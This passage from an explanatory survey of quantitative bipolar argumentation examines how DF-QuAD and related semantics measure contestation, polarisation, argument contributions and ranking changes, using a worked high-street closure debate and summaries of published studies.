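Even the smaller force can miss contested claims. A1 ("Shops lose customers who drive") has a base score of 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.5, but no supporters in the graph. Its smaller force is therefore 0, although most people would call it contested. The reasons that make A1 plausible are reflected in its base score, which this measure doesn't include. Counting the base score as an extra supporter would give A1 a contestation of 0.5, but it would also treat a neutral base score of 0.5 on a root claim as an argument for that claim.

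A value of 0 could also mean that nobody has looked for objections, or that people raised ten and others refuted them all. It makes sense for a refuted objection to stop counting, but a reader deciding whether to trust the claim needs to know that somebody raised it. Reporting the number of arguments on each side next to the forces would distinguish these cases.

Another way to keep the two sides apart is to give each argument two scores from the start. Wang and Shen (2026), in *Convergent Semantics for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, assign an *acceptability* degree, which depends on the base score and the supporters, and a *rejectability* degree, which depends on the attackers. In one version, which uses only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker, the degrees are

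σ⁺ = τ + (1 − τ) · s / (1 + s)

σ⁻ = a / (1 + a)

where s and a are the impacts of the strongest supporter and attacker. An argument's impact is its own acceptability divided by 1 plus its rejectability. With one unattacked argument on each side, the three debates that DF-QuAD scores 0.5 become (0.50, 0), (0.62, 0.23) and (0.74, 0.47). The plausible claim with strong arguments on both sides gets (0.95, 0.47) and no longer looks settled.

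Wang and Shen mainly wanted a semantics that converges on every graph, including those with cycles, and theirs does. They don't offer the pair as a measure of contestation, and it doesn't quite work as one. A claim with a base score of 0.74, no supporters and the same attacker would also get (0.74, 0.47), because the first number combines the base score with the support. The two forces, v⁺ and v⁻, leave the base score out, so showing them beside the strength is probably the simplest remedy for a system that already runs DF-QuAD.

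Several other measures apply to a whole graph rather than to one claim. *Measuring Disagreement in Argumentation Graphs* measures how much conflict there is in a set of arguments and attacks. In *Quantifying Disagreement in Argument-based Reasoning*, Booth, Caminada and colleagues measure how far apart a graph's reasonable positions are. The Nixon graph, for example, allows two opposite positions. These measures can compare debates, but they don't show which claim is in dispute.

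### What saturation does to these measures

Both force-based measures become unreliable when a claim has many direct arguments, because each force approaches 1 and barely changes as more are added. If every argument has a strength of 0.5, a claim with three supporters and three attackers has supporting and attacking forces of 0.875 each. A claim with fifty supporters and five attackers has a supporting force of almost 1 and an attacking force of 0.969, so it scores as more contested on both measures than the evenly divided claim. The error is larger under D₁, where the fifty-to-five claim scores 250 and the evenly divided claim scores 9.

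How often saturation matters depends on the debate. In the Kialo data that Thieyre and colleagues collected, 95% of claims have at most four direct arguments and 99% have at most seven. If seven arguments of strength 0.5 split four to three, the forces are 0.94 and 0.88, which are still distinguishable. The most discussed claim has 152 direct arguments, and if those were of the same strength and split evenly, or even three to one, both forces would be indistinguishable from 1. Saturation therefore affects only the few claims that attract the most arguments, but these are often the ones where people most want to measure contestation.

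Adding strengths avoids the ceiling. Let P be the sum of the supporters' strengths and N the sum of the attackers'. As an illustration, one could define

K = 2 · min(P, N) / (1 + P + N)

The 1 in the denominator keeps K low when there is little argument. K is 0 with no arguments, 0.38 with a single argument of 0.3 on each side, and 0.64 with a single argument of 0.9 on each side. The claim with three supporters and three attackers gets 0.75, and the one with fifty supporters and five attackers gets 0.18, which seems like the right order.

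But K can hide a strong objection when a claim has many supporters. If a claim has one unanswered attacker of strength 0.9 and fifty supporters of strength 0.5, K is only 0.07, while the smaller force is 0.9. An engineer checking whether a bridge will stand should prefer the smaller force, since one sound objection may be enough to stop the project. K better describes how evenly a public debate divides, provided that someone has merged duplicate arguments. Otherwise a campaign could make a dispute seem to disappear by posting its own arguments repeatedly.

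### Disagreement between people

Researchers who study polarisation usually measure people's opinions, not the arguments for them. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) uses a definition by Jang and colleagues that separates *contention* (how much a population disagrees) from importance (how many people care). With two opposing stances, contention is four times the product of their population shares. An even split gives 1, and a 90% to 10% split gives 0.36.

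The distance between the camps can also matter. *Quantifying Controversy in Social Media* (2015) describes a measure by Morales and colleagues in which each user has a position from −1 to 1. The measure multiplies half the distance between the two camps' average positions by a factor that falls as their sizes become unequal. Two camps of equal size score 1 if they are at −1 and 1, and 0.3 if they are at −0.3 and 0.3.

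Alsinet, Argelich and colleagues (2023), in *On the Complexity of the Bipartite Polarization Problem*, also include tone in their polarisation score for online debates. They define each user's position as the average side taken by that user's comments. The score is high when two camps of similar size hold firm positions and reply to each other with hostility. If the camps are equal, fully committed and reply only to each other, the score is 1 when every reply is as negative as the scale allows and 0.5 when every reply is neutral. A courteous debate would therefore score as less polarised than a rude one with the same arguments.

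Averaging can hide this kind of disagreement before DF-QuAD runs. Thieyre and colleagues give the example of a claim on Kialo, in a debate about eating meat, that the taste of meat brings many people pleasure. Of its 185 voters, 66 gave it the lowest of five ratings and 45 the highest. Their formula averages the votes to about 0.42, close to the result if everyone had chosen a middling rating. With the votes scaled from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is 0.40, close to the maximum of 0.5.

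The same spread can be measured in the claim's strength. Each participant has a separate graph, with their own base scores and arrows, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength in each. The standard deviation of these strengths measures how far the participants' conclusions differ. (This, too, is an illustration.) Suppose that in the high-street debate a resident is certain that most customers already walk and gives R1 a base score of 1, while a shopkeeper gives it 0, and they agree on everything else. The closure's strength is 0.9 in the resident's graph and 0.5 in the shopkeeper's, so the standard deviation is 0.2. If the town averages their ratings of R1 and uses a single graph, the closure scores 0.70, which doesn't show that they disagree.

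The forces in one shared graph don't determine the spread, because contestation and disagreement can each be high while the other is zero. If everybody accepts the same graph, with forces of 0.9 on both sides, everybody gets the same strength and the spread is 0. If all participants start from 0.5, but half know only the supporters and half only the attackers, their strengths are 0.95 and 0.05 and the spread is 0.45. If there are no arguments, but half the participants start from 0.9 and half from 0.1, the spread is 0.4.

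Simulations by Proietti and Chiarella, in *Measuring bi-polarization with argument graphs*, also show that one shared graph can reveal little about opinions. Twenty simulated agents each hold four of forty arguments about a topic. An agent's opinion is the topic's strength given those four arguments. Agents mostly talk to others with similar opinions, and in each conversation one agent gains a new argument and drops an old one. Proietti and Chiarella compared three graphs, each with twenty arguments for the topic and twenty against.

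| Arguments for the topic | Topic's strength in the whole graph | Runs ending in two opposed camps, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 direct supporters | 0.5 | 424 |
| 10 direct supporters, 10 rebuttals of attackers | 0.625 | 433 |
| 20 rebuttals of attackers | 0.75 | 415 |

The simulation calculates strengths with its own formula, not DF-QuAD. If the topic has a base score of 0.5 and every argument has a base score of 1, DF-QuAD gives the topic a strength of 0.5 in all three graphs. In the last graph, every objection is refuted and both forces are 0, so neither force-based measure detects contestation. Yet the agents split into opposed camps in 83% of the runs, because few of them hold both an objection and its rebuttal. The agents remember only four arguments, fewer than real people do, so the percentages mean little outside the simulation, but the mechanism is plausible.

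Comparing only the final strengths can also miss disagreement, since two people may reach the same score for different reasons. In *How Much Do I Argue Like You?*, Brenneis et al. propose a distance between two people's weighted argument graphs. This measure could help group people who argue alike or explain why two organisations reach different conclusions.

### Merging the graphs of opposed citizens

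In *Argumentation for Common Ground*, Elisa Cavatorta and Antonio Rago combine the separate graphs of people in conflict to look for terms that both sides could accept. They study the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and model a peace agreement as a set of clauses, each either included or excluded.

Each citizen's graph has three layers. Reasons attack or support clauses and other reasons, and clauses attack or support whole agreements. If a citizen endorses a clause, it supports every agreement that contains it and attacks every agreement that leaves it out. If the citizen rejects the clause, it attacks the agreements that contain it and supports the others. All agreements start with a score of 0.5. Merging two graphs means keeping a single copy of each agreement and connecting both citizens' clause arguments to it, without mixing their reasons. The agreements that end above 0.5 form the *zone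 of possible agreement*.

Cavatorta and Rago use quadratic energy because DF-QuAD can violate strict monotonicity. Saturation seems a better reason for this choice, because with eight clauses and two parties, every agreement has sixteen direct arguments.

Cavatorta and Rago illustrate the method with two clauses, a stop to settlement building and Palestinian recognition of Israel. An Israeli citizen wants only recognition, and a Palestinian citizen wants only the stop to building. An agreement with both clauses is each citizen's second choice but ranks first in the merged graph, because both have conceded a point against their own position, which weakens their opposition to the clause they dislike. Counting these concessions is the method's most attractive feature, since a list of endorsed clauses would show only total disagreement. It also gives people a reason to hide their concessions,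 and Cavatorta and Rago assume for now that everyone is truthful.

But the zone also contains a second agreement, in which Palestinians recognise Israel and settlement building continues. It ranks last of the four for the Palestinian citizen, and is in the zone only because the Israeli citizen's arguments for it are stronger than the Palestinian citizen's arguments against it. Calling it mutually acceptable is therefore misleading. The merged score hides the conflict, just as a single strength does. A simple fix would be to also require a strength above 0.5 in each citizen's own graph. In this example, only the agreement with both clauses would pass.

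Cavatorta and Rago prove that if two citizens disagree on every clause with equal strength, every agreement scores exactly 0.5 and the zone is empty. An empty zone is the right answer here, but the agreements would also score 0.5 if neither citizen had given any arguments. A mediator should respond very differently to those two situations.

One test of the method used an earlier survey in which 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians ranked agreements built from eight clauses, including prisoner amnesty, water rights and the status of Jerusalem. The survey didn't record reasons, so each clause's strength was set by the margin between the shares of a population that wanted it in and out. If 70% wanted a clause in and 30% wanted it out, its strength was 0.4. The merged graph's ranking of 64 agreements had a Spearman correlation of 0.448 with the respondents' ranking. This is a moderate match,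 and the test was rather easy because the clause strengths came from the same survey.

The method was no better at separating acceptable agreements from unacceptable ones than accepting everything would have been. A majority of the pooled respondents preferred 56 of the 64 agreements to the status quo, and the merged graph ranked 63 above it. The method's precision was 0.873 and its recall 0.982, whereas accepting all 64 would have scored 0.875 and 1. These figures imply that it accepted all eight agreements the majority didn't prefer and rejected one the majority did prefer. A pooled majority also doesn't show that both populations accept an agreement, since overwhelming support in one can outweigh opposition in the other.

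In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 searched published opinion polls for reasons, and people checked each one against its source. This produced 29 reasons, 14 from Israeli opinion and 15 from Palestinian opinion. Each reason's base score was the population share reported in the poll, so 69% satisfaction with a prisoner release became a supporting argument with a base score of 0.69. Unrestricted access to holy sites, the only change both sides endorsed, appeared in more of the zone's agreements than any other clause, and recognition of Israel appeared in the fewest. The method is meant to produce this pattern, but the experiment had no separate record of what people would accept to compare the results with.

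Using poll shares as base scores also lets unpopular reasons count in favour of a clause. If 20% of people accept a reason, it enters as a supporter of strength 0.2, and nothing in the graph represents the other 80%. Some of them may reject the reason, while others may never have thought about it. A mediator would want to tell these groups apart, because the first needs persuading and the second may only need to hear the argument.

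## Which arguments a claim's score depends on

Someone who disagrees with the high-street closure's strength of 0.70 will want to know which of the four arguments to dispute. An argument's *contribution* is the amount by which it changes a claim's strength, and there are several ways to measure it. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) compares the main ones. These measures give different results even in a debate this small. R1 ("Most customers already walk") ties for the largest contribution on one measure and has the smallest on another.

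### Three measures on the high street

*Removal* measures an argument's contribution by deleting it, recalculating the claim's strength and subtracting the result from the original strength. Without A1 ("Shops lose customers who drive"), the closure claim C would have a strength of 0.9, so A1 contributes 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Without R1, A1 would attack C at its full strength of 0.8 and C would fall to 0.5, so R1 contributes 0.2. Deleting S1 ("The air gets cleaner") lowers C to 0.55, and deleting S2 ("More people visit on foot") lowers it to 0.60.

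The *gradient* is the rate at which the claim's strength changes as an argument's base score changes. For the high street, DF-QuAD's formulas combine into

σ(C) = 0.5 + 0.5 · [1 − (1 − τ(S1)) · (1 − τ(S2)) − τ(A1) · (1 − τ(R1))]

and the slope with respect to τ(R1) is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Raising R1's base score by 0.1 would therefore raise C by 0.04. A1's slope is −0.25. (It would be −0.5 if one varied A1's strength instead of its base score, because R1 halves every change to the base score before it reaches C.)

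The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the arguments are the players, and they join the debate one at a time. An argument's Shapley value is the change in the claim's strength when that argument joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. With n arguments, this is

φ(x) = Σ [ |X|! · (n − |X| − 1)! / n! ] · [σ(C) with X and x − σ(C) with X alone]

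summing over every set X of the other arguments. The high street has 24 orders. A1 joins before R1 in half of them and lowers C by 0.4. In the other half R1 is already there to weaken it, and A1 lowers C by only 0.2. The average is −0.3.

| Argument | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, shops lose customers who drive | −0.2 | −0.25 | −0.3 |
| R1, most customers already walk | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
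| S1, the air gets cleaner | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| S2, more people visit on foot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.175 |

Removing an argument shows what the score would be if nobody had made it, or if a moderator struck it out. If a reader doubts an argument's rating, the gradient shows whether a small correction would matter. The gradient can also be computed for the claim's own base score. That slope is 0.6 here, so the closure's score is more sensitive to the council's starting assumption than to any of the four arguments.

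The Shapley value divides credit among the arguments. The four values add up to 0.2, which is how far the debate has raised C above its base score, whereas the removal figures add up to 0.25. R1's value is low because half the orders add it before A1, when it has nothing to rebut, but in a real debate a rebuttal comes after the argument it answers. Averaging only over orders that follow this rule gives R1 0.2 and A1 −0.4, and the total is still 0.2. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since thirty arguments have over a billion subsets.

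Kampik and colleagues include a variant of removal that first deletes every attack and support on the argument being measured. This gives A1 a contribution of −0.4, the effect it would have if R1 did not weaken it. The other three arguments keep their removal scores because nothing attacks or supports them.

### What a measure should satisfy

Kampik and colleagues propose four main principles.

- *Contribution existence*: if a claim's strength differs from its base score, at least one other argument has a contribution other than zero. The quantitative version requires the contributions to add up to the difference.
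- *Directionality*: an argument with no path of arrows to the claim contributes zero.
- *Local faithfulness*: if an argument's contribution is positive, slightly raising its base score raises the claim's strength, and if it is negative, slightly raising its base score lowers the claim's strength.
- *Counterfactuality*: the contribution is positive exactly when deleting the argument would lower the claim's strength, and negative exactly when deleting it would raise the claim's strength.

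| Principle, under DF-QuAD | Removal | Gradient | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution existence | no | no | yes |
| Quantitative contribution existence | no | no | yes |
| Directionality | yes | yes | yes |
| Local faithfulness | no | yes | no |
| Counterfactuality | yes | no | no |

No measure could meet the whole list, because local faithfulness and counterfactuality can contradict each other. Kampik and colleagues show this with a graph in which one supporter and two attackers of a claim all rest on the same argument, which could be a traffic survey. These three arguments have base scores of 0, so all their strength comes from the survey. If the claim starts at 0.5 and the survey has a base score of x, the claim ends at 0.5 − 0.5 · x(1 − x). With x = 0.6, that is 0.38. Deleting the survey would raise the claim to 0.5, so by counterfactuality the survey counts against it. But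 raising the survey's score to 0.7 would also raise the claim, to 0.395, so by local faithfulness the survey counts in its favour. A system that reports a single number for the survey's influence can show only one of these results.

This conflict can arise only when an argument reaches the claim by more than one path. In a tree, such as the high street example, each argument has only one path to the claim. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2023), in *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)*, prove that the direction of an argument's influence then depends only on the number of attacks along that path. Raising the argument's base score never lowers the claim's score if the number is even, as it is for R1, and never raises it if the number is odd.

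### Arguments that hide one another

Yin, Potyka and Toni also give an exact formula for the gradient of a direct attacker or supporter. One factor is the product of 1 − σ over the other arguments on the same side, so if S2 had strength 1, S1's gradient would be 0. Removing S1 would not change C's score either, because S2 alone would bring C's combined support to 1. Only S1's Shapley value would be above 0, at 0.15, because S1 is added before S2 in half the orders.

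If S1 and S2 both had strength 1 and nobody had objected, the debate would have raised C from 0.5 to 1, yet removal and the gradient would give both supporters a contribution of 0. This is how the two measures violate contribution existence. (Under quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule they satisfy it.)

Saturation produces a milder form of the same problem even when no argument is certain. If a claim with a base score of 0.5 has ten supporters of strength 0.5 and no attackers, deleting any one of them lowers its strength by about 0.0005. A program that summarised the debate by leaving out every argument with a removal score below 0.01 would leave out all ten, although each has a Shapley value of about 0.05.

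One remedy is to measure arguments in groups, and *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2025) extends all these measures to sets of arguments. Deleting S1 and S2 together from the original high-street debate lowers C's score from 0.7 to 0.3, a contribution of 0.4, although their separate removal scores add up to only 0.25. The Shapley version can treat all of one speaker's arguments as a single player, which seems a better way to compare speakers than adding up the scores of their individual arguments.

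Under DF-QuAD, if a claim's final score differs from its base score, then removing some set of other arguments changes the final score. This property, called contribution existence, holds trivially for sets, because removing every other argument always returns the claim to its base score. Finding out which arguments matter still requires searching for a small set whose removal changes the score.

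A group of arguments can also move a claim's score in the opposite direction from each of its members. Naudot and colleagues give an example under quadratic energy in which two arguments each lower a claim's score but together raise it. This can also happen under DF-QuAD. Suppose the closure has a base score of 0.5 and faces the objection, rated 1, that nobody has asked the residents. Two replies, rated 0.5 each, cite a survey and a public meeting that both came out against the closure. Each reply attacks both the objection and the closure.

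With both replies, the closure has a strength of about 0.094. Deleting either one raises it to 0.125, since the other still answers the objection, but deleting both lowers it to 0. A campaigner for the closure who looked only at single deletions would try to discredit both replies and end up lowering its strength.

### Changing how much each argument counts

A person disputing a claim's score may already have another score in mind. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) look for arrow weights that would produce the desired score without changing the base scores.

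They first prove which strengths a claim can have in an acyclic graph. The claim is strongest when every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when direct attacks on it have weight 1, its direct supports have weight 0, and the weights elsewhere make its attackers as strong as possible. It can also have any strength in between. For the high-street closure, the possible strengths range from 0.1 to 0.9.

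To find suitable weights, the program changes each one by 0.00001 and records how much the claim's strength changes. It then adjusts all the weights in proportion to their effects, keeps them between 0 and 1, and repeats until the strength is within 0.01 of the target. If 1,000 rounds aren't enough, it tries again from different starting weights.

Suppose a shopkeeper thinks the closure deserves a score of only 0.5. An algorithm that starts with every weight at 1 and follows the slopes in small steps reaches that score with weights of about 0.60 on S1's support, 0.70 on S2's support and 0.53 on R1's attack. Setting R1's weight to 0 and leaving the others at 1 gives the same score but expresses a different opinion. The first solution makes every point in favour of the closure count for somewhat less, while the second means that the worry about drivers isn't answered by the fact that most customers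 walk. The algorithm finds only one solution, and the shopkeeper still has to decide whether it represents the debate fairly.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs of each size, under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule. It reached the target every time. It needed 1.014 attempts on average under DF-QuAD, and the average running time stayed below 1.5 seconds. The method also succeeded on every graph in a denser set shaped like neural networks and scored with the MLP-based rule, where the slowest group averaged 12.5 seconds. These results are good, but the target was always the midpoint of the attainable range, so a solution always existed and the tests included no targets near the limits.

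In their motivating example, a recommender rates a film 0.827, but a user thinks it deserves 0.3. The film's two supporters, its acting and its themes, have strengths of only 0.168 and 0.125, and its one attacker has a strength of 0.02. Nearly all of the rating therefore comes from the film's base score, which the weights can't change. Even the least favourable weights leave the film above 0.77, so this user would have to dispute the base score or add an objection.

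### Changing base scores to change a ranking

Disputes are often about which of two options should win rather than about a particular score. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* gives the example of a credit application that succeeds only if the argument for acceptance is stronger than the argument for rejection. The aim is to reverse the order of the two arguments with the smallest possible total change in base scores.

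Suppose the town's alternative to closing the high street is a one-way system with a strength of 0.65 and no arguments in common with the closure. If only the base scores of S1, S2, A1 and R1 may change, the smallest change that ranks the closure below the one-way system is to lower R1's base score from 0.5 to just under 0.375, because R1 has the steepest gradient. An opponent of the closure could look for evidence that fewer customers walk than people assume.

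If two claims have the same attackers and supporters and their own base scores are fixed, the weaker claim can never overtake the stronger one under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy or the Euler-based rule.

In the experiments on layered graphs with the claims to be ranked in the last layer, the search's success depended heavily on which layers it could change.

| Arguments in each layer | First layer changeable | Middle layers changeable | All changeable |
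|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

Ranking eight claims was much harder than ranking three, which isn't surprising since eight claims have 40,320 possible orders and three have six. The search succeeded every time on a separate set of graphs built to have a solution.

The column for the first layer is discouraging because, in a model of a credit decision, that layer would probably hold the facts about the applicant, which are what an applicant can correct. The successful changes were also large in the two smaller layouts. When only the middle layers could change, they were closer to rewriting the debate than to correcting it, averaging 0.30 and 0.39 per argument on a scale from 0 to 1.

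### Explaining why a ranking changed

People also dispute a result because it has changed. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) compares a graph before and after an update to find the changes that reversed the ranking of two claims. It defines three kinds of explanation for the reversal.

- A set of changes is *sufficient* if making those changes alone would alter the ranking.
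- It is *counterfactual* if it is sufficient and undoing it, while keeping all the other changes, would restore the old ranking.
- It is *necessary* if it is sufficient, every sufficient set includes at least one of its changes, and no smaller set meets these conditions.

Suppose the closure leads the one-way system by 0.70 to 0.65. Overnight, a survey lowers R1's base score from 0.5 to 0.3, a bus company adds an objection (A2, strength 0.4), and a resident adds a supporting argument (S3, strength 0.5). By morning, the closure's score has fallen to 0.58 and it has lost its lead.

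| Changes in force | Strength of the closure | Still ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.70 | yes |
| R1 lowered | 0.62 | no |
| A2 added | 0.58 | no |
| S3 added | 0.75 | yes |
| R1 lowered, A2 added | 0.53 | no |
| R1 lowered, S3 added | 0.67 | yes |
| A2 added, S3 added | 0.63 | no |
| all three | 0.58 | no |

The change to R1 and the addition of A2 are each sufficient alone, but only A2 is counterfactual alone. If the bus company withdrew its objection, the closure would regain the lead at 0.67, but restoring R1 would leave it behind at 0.63. The necessary explanation is R1 and A2 together, because the ranking could not have changed without at least one of them. Supporters of the closure should therefore concentrate on the bus company's objection, even though the survey alone would also have put the closure behind.

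Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón prove that explanations exist whenever the ranking has changed, and that there is nothing to explain when it hasn't. They provide a program that finds the explanations, but they did not test it on real debates because they saw too few practical uses of such graphs.

### One correction, many cases

All these methods revise a single graph. ArgEval builds general graphs from clinical guidelines, so one correction can affect many patients. Dejl and colleagues tested this on nine treatments and 360 invented glioblastoma patients, using labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They chose a version of the system with middling accuracy and corrected its output for one patient.

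The system had ranked two unsuitable treatments, surgery and the stronger of two courses of radiotherapy, above a suitable drug. For the radiotherapy, the graph already contained the right objections, but the supporting arguments outweighed them. Dejl and colleagues raised the objections' base scores and slightly lowered those of the supporting arguments, which brought the treatment's score to just below 0.5. For surgery, the graph listed the reasons against operating, but the language model hadn't identified them as applying to a tumour in the thalamus. Because the base scores weren't at fault, Dejl and colleagues instead reworded the descriptions of two patient characteristics.

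Across all 360 patients, the corrections raised the share of scores that matched their labels from 80.1% to 87.8%. Direct answers from the same language model matched 87.75% of the time, so the corrections made a mediocre version about as accurate as asking the model directly.

The test favoured the method. The patients cover every combination of a few characteristics, and a third of them have a tumour in the thalamus, so a correction for one such patient would apply to many others. The people making the corrections also knew the right answers. Still, changing a few numbers and two descriptions fixed errors well beyond the case being corrected. Finding the two faults required reading the graph, because adjusting base scores would not have revealed that the model had misidentified the tumour's location.

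## Choosing which contested claim to engage

A participant in the high-street debate who has time for only one more argument has ten options, since the new argument can support or attack any of the five existing ones. The participant may be a person or a language-model agent (a program in which a language model chooses its own next steps). In either case, the best option depends on what the participant wants.

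### What the agent wants

An agent trying to change the score of the root claim C needs the argument that moves that score furthest in the intended direction. For a supporter of the closure, that argument is an attack on A1 ("Shops lose customers who drive").

If the agent wants to find out whether the closure is a good idea, it isn't trying to push C's score up or down. It should look for the claim whose uncertainty could change that score most. R1 ("Most customers already walk") is a good candidate. If its base score could be anything from 0 to 1, C's final score could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, while the same uncertainty about S2 ("More people visit on foot") would move C only between 0.6 and 0.8. Somebody could also check R1 by standing in the street and counting.

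An agent looking for common ground should compare the participants' own graphs. The resident rated R1 at 1 and the shopkeeper rated it at 0, but they agreed on everything else, so a count that both accepted would bring their scores for C together, whatever the result. Adding a third supporter of strength 0.5 would raise both scores by 0.05 and leave the gap between them unchanged.

To fill gaps in the debate, the agent should engage arguments that nobody has tested. S1 ("The air gets cleaner"), S2 and R1 have no replies. *A parametrized ranking-based semantics compatible with persuasion principles* points out that an unattacked argument in an unfinished debate may not have faced its objections yet. The agent should therefore look for objections to these three, even if it favours the closure.

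### Where one new argument does most

Suppose the new argument has a strength of 0.5. The table shows C's strength under DF-QuAD after each possible move, starting from 0.70.

| Move | New strength of C |
|---|---|
| Attack A1, or support R1 | 0.80 |
| Support C, S1 or S2 | 0.75 |
| Attack S2 | 0.65 |
| Attack S1 | 0.625 |
| Attack R1 | 0.60 |
| Attack C | 0.55 |
| Support A1 | 0.50 |

Attacking A1 raises C twice as much as adding a third supporter. C's supporters already have a joint force of 0.8, so a new one can add only half of the remaining 0.2, or 0.1. A1 has a strength of 0.4, and the new attack removes half of that, or 0.2. When a claim has a single, unsupported objection, rebutting it raises the claim more than adding a supporter does if the objection's strength is greater than 1 minus the supporters' joint force. If A1's strength had been 0.1, a third supporter would have raised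 C more.

Opponents of the closure should also focus on A1. Supporting A1 cancels R1's attack, restores A1 to 0.8 and lowers C to 0.50, whereas a new direct objection to C would leave C at 0.55.

### Rules for picking a target

Ranking objections by the strength they have left would keep A1 as a candidate, because the existing answer removed only half its strength. The rule "answer the strongest unanswered objection" excludes A1 because it already has an answer, and here it leaves no objection to answer.

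If a claim's contestation is the smaller of its supporting and attacking forces, the rule "engage the most contested claim" picks C, because only C has arguments on both sides. This leaves open whether the agent should add a supporter for C or deal with A1. If A1's base score counts as an argument in its favour, A1 becomes the most contested claim, so the rule picks the best target.

Choosing the move with the largest effect on the root leads the agent directly to A1. This takes little computation, since the agent can try every move and recalculate. But looking only one move ahead can lead to a worse final result. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has a supporting force of 0.8 and two unanswered objections, each of strength 0.9. Its strength is 0.405, and the agent has two new arguments, each of strength 0.5. Rebutting one objection lowers the attacking force by only 0.045, because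 the other objection keeps it high, while adding a supporter raises the supporting force by 0.1. The agent therefore adds a supporter, then another for the same reason, and the claim ends at 0.48. Rebutting both objections would have raised it to 0.55.

Checking the least certain base score suits an agent that wants the truth, but it doesn't account for how much that score affects C's strength. If people's ratings of S2 range from 0 to 1 and their ratings of R1 range from 0.2 to 0.8, S2 is less certain, but R1 could change C's strength by 0.24, compared with only 0.20 for S2.

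If the town only has to choose between the closure and the one-way system, which scores 0.65, even a large effect may not matter. The closure falls behind the one-way system at an R1 rating of 0.375, so if everybody rates R1 above that, further work on R1 can't change the decision.

Research on Dung's attack-only graphs has made this idea precise. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) presents a definition by Odekerken and colleagues, in which an argument is *stable* if its status stays the same whichever of the uncertain arguments and attacks turn out to exist. An uncertain element is *relevant* if settling it may be needed to reach stability. In the museum example, whether today is a public holiday is relevant to whether the museum is open. If it is certain that the museum has announced it opens every Monday this summer, the holiday is no longer relevant. According to *Relevance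 for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025), the difficulty of finding what is relevant can be exponential for a single argument's status, but it is lower when the question is whether a given set of arguments is acceptable together.

### When the most contested claim is a bad target

A claim can stay contested after it has stopped affecting the root. Suppose somebody objects that lorries couldn't deliver to the shops (A2, base score 0.8), and someone else replies that the back lane is wide enough for them. After much argument about the lane, the reply has a force of 0.9 on each side and a strength of 0.5. At this point the lane is well worth discussing, because C would be 0.70 if the lane were certainly wide enough and 0.46 if it certainly weren't.

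The council then exempts deliveries from the ban. This second attack on A2 has a strength of 1, so it reduces A2 to 0 whatever the width of the lane, and C is now 0.70 in either case. The arguments about the lane remain, so an agent that chose claims by how contested they are would keep returning to them. Choosing claims by their effect on the root avoids this. If the exemption had a strength of 0.95, the lane could still move C, but only by about 0.01.

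Other disputes do affect the root, but evidence can't settle them. In a simpler debate with only two arguments, cleaner air supports the closure and lost trade counts against it. A resident and a trader both rate each argument at 0.9. The resident gives the air a weight of 1 and trade 0.4, and the trader reverses these weights. With a neutral base score, the closure has a strength of 0.77 for the resident and 0.23 for the trader. If careful studies then raise both arguments to certainty, the scores move slightly further apart, to 0.80 and 0.20, even though the two people agree on every fact.

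An agent should suspect a dispute of this kind when people say they would keep their position even if the other side's facts were right. Presenting more evidence is then a poor use of its turn. It could instead look for a proposal that gives both sides something, such as closing the street only on Sundays, or report the disagreement and stop.

The system in *Rashomon Memory* (2026) takes the second course. It proposes answers to a query from different perspectives on an agent's memories and uses each perspective to attack the others' proposals. If the grounded extension is empty, the system presents all the proposals as legitimate and gives the reasons for each attack. That seems right for a conflict of values, but an empty extension could also come from a factual conflict that nobody has investigated.

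### Simulated agents that choose their moves

*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) compares two selection rules. A simulated machine and a simulated human start on opposite sides of a claim. Each knows 15 of the debate's 30 arguments and has random base scores and a randomly chosen semantics (QuAD, DF-QuAD, Euler-based or quadratic energy). They take turns sharing arguments, and the conflict counts as resolved if their final scores for the claim are on the same side of 0.5.

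A *greedy* machine shares the strongest argument it has for its side, while a *counterfactual* machine shares the one that would change the claim's score the most in its own version of the graph. In one of the paper's examples, the machine scores a claim at 0.34 and the human wants to raise it. An argument that the machine rates 0.6 attacks an objection and raises the claim's score to 0.42. Another, which it rates 0.5, backs up an existing supporter and raises the score to 0.546, which resolves the conflict.

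The table compares the two machines over 1,000 exchanges each. In both cases the human used the counterfactual rule and rated new arguments 0.2 lower to imitate confirmation bias. The machine gave a base score of 0.5 to every argument it learned.

| | Greedy machine | Counterfactual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts resolved | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Resolved conflicts in which the human came round | 31.5% | 41.5% |
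| Machine's moves that were the best available for changing the human's score | 37.5% | 50.5% |

Choosing by effect therefore worked better than choosing by strength, but the extra agreement came from the human conceding more often. Multiplying the first two rows shows that the human conceded in about 13% of all exchanges with the greedy machine and 20% with the counterfactual one, while the machine conceded in 28% to 29% in both cases. Resolution was highest, at 55.5%, with a greedy machine that accepted every argument it was given. The arguments were random and had no right answer, so Rago and colleagues could measure agreement but not accuracy.

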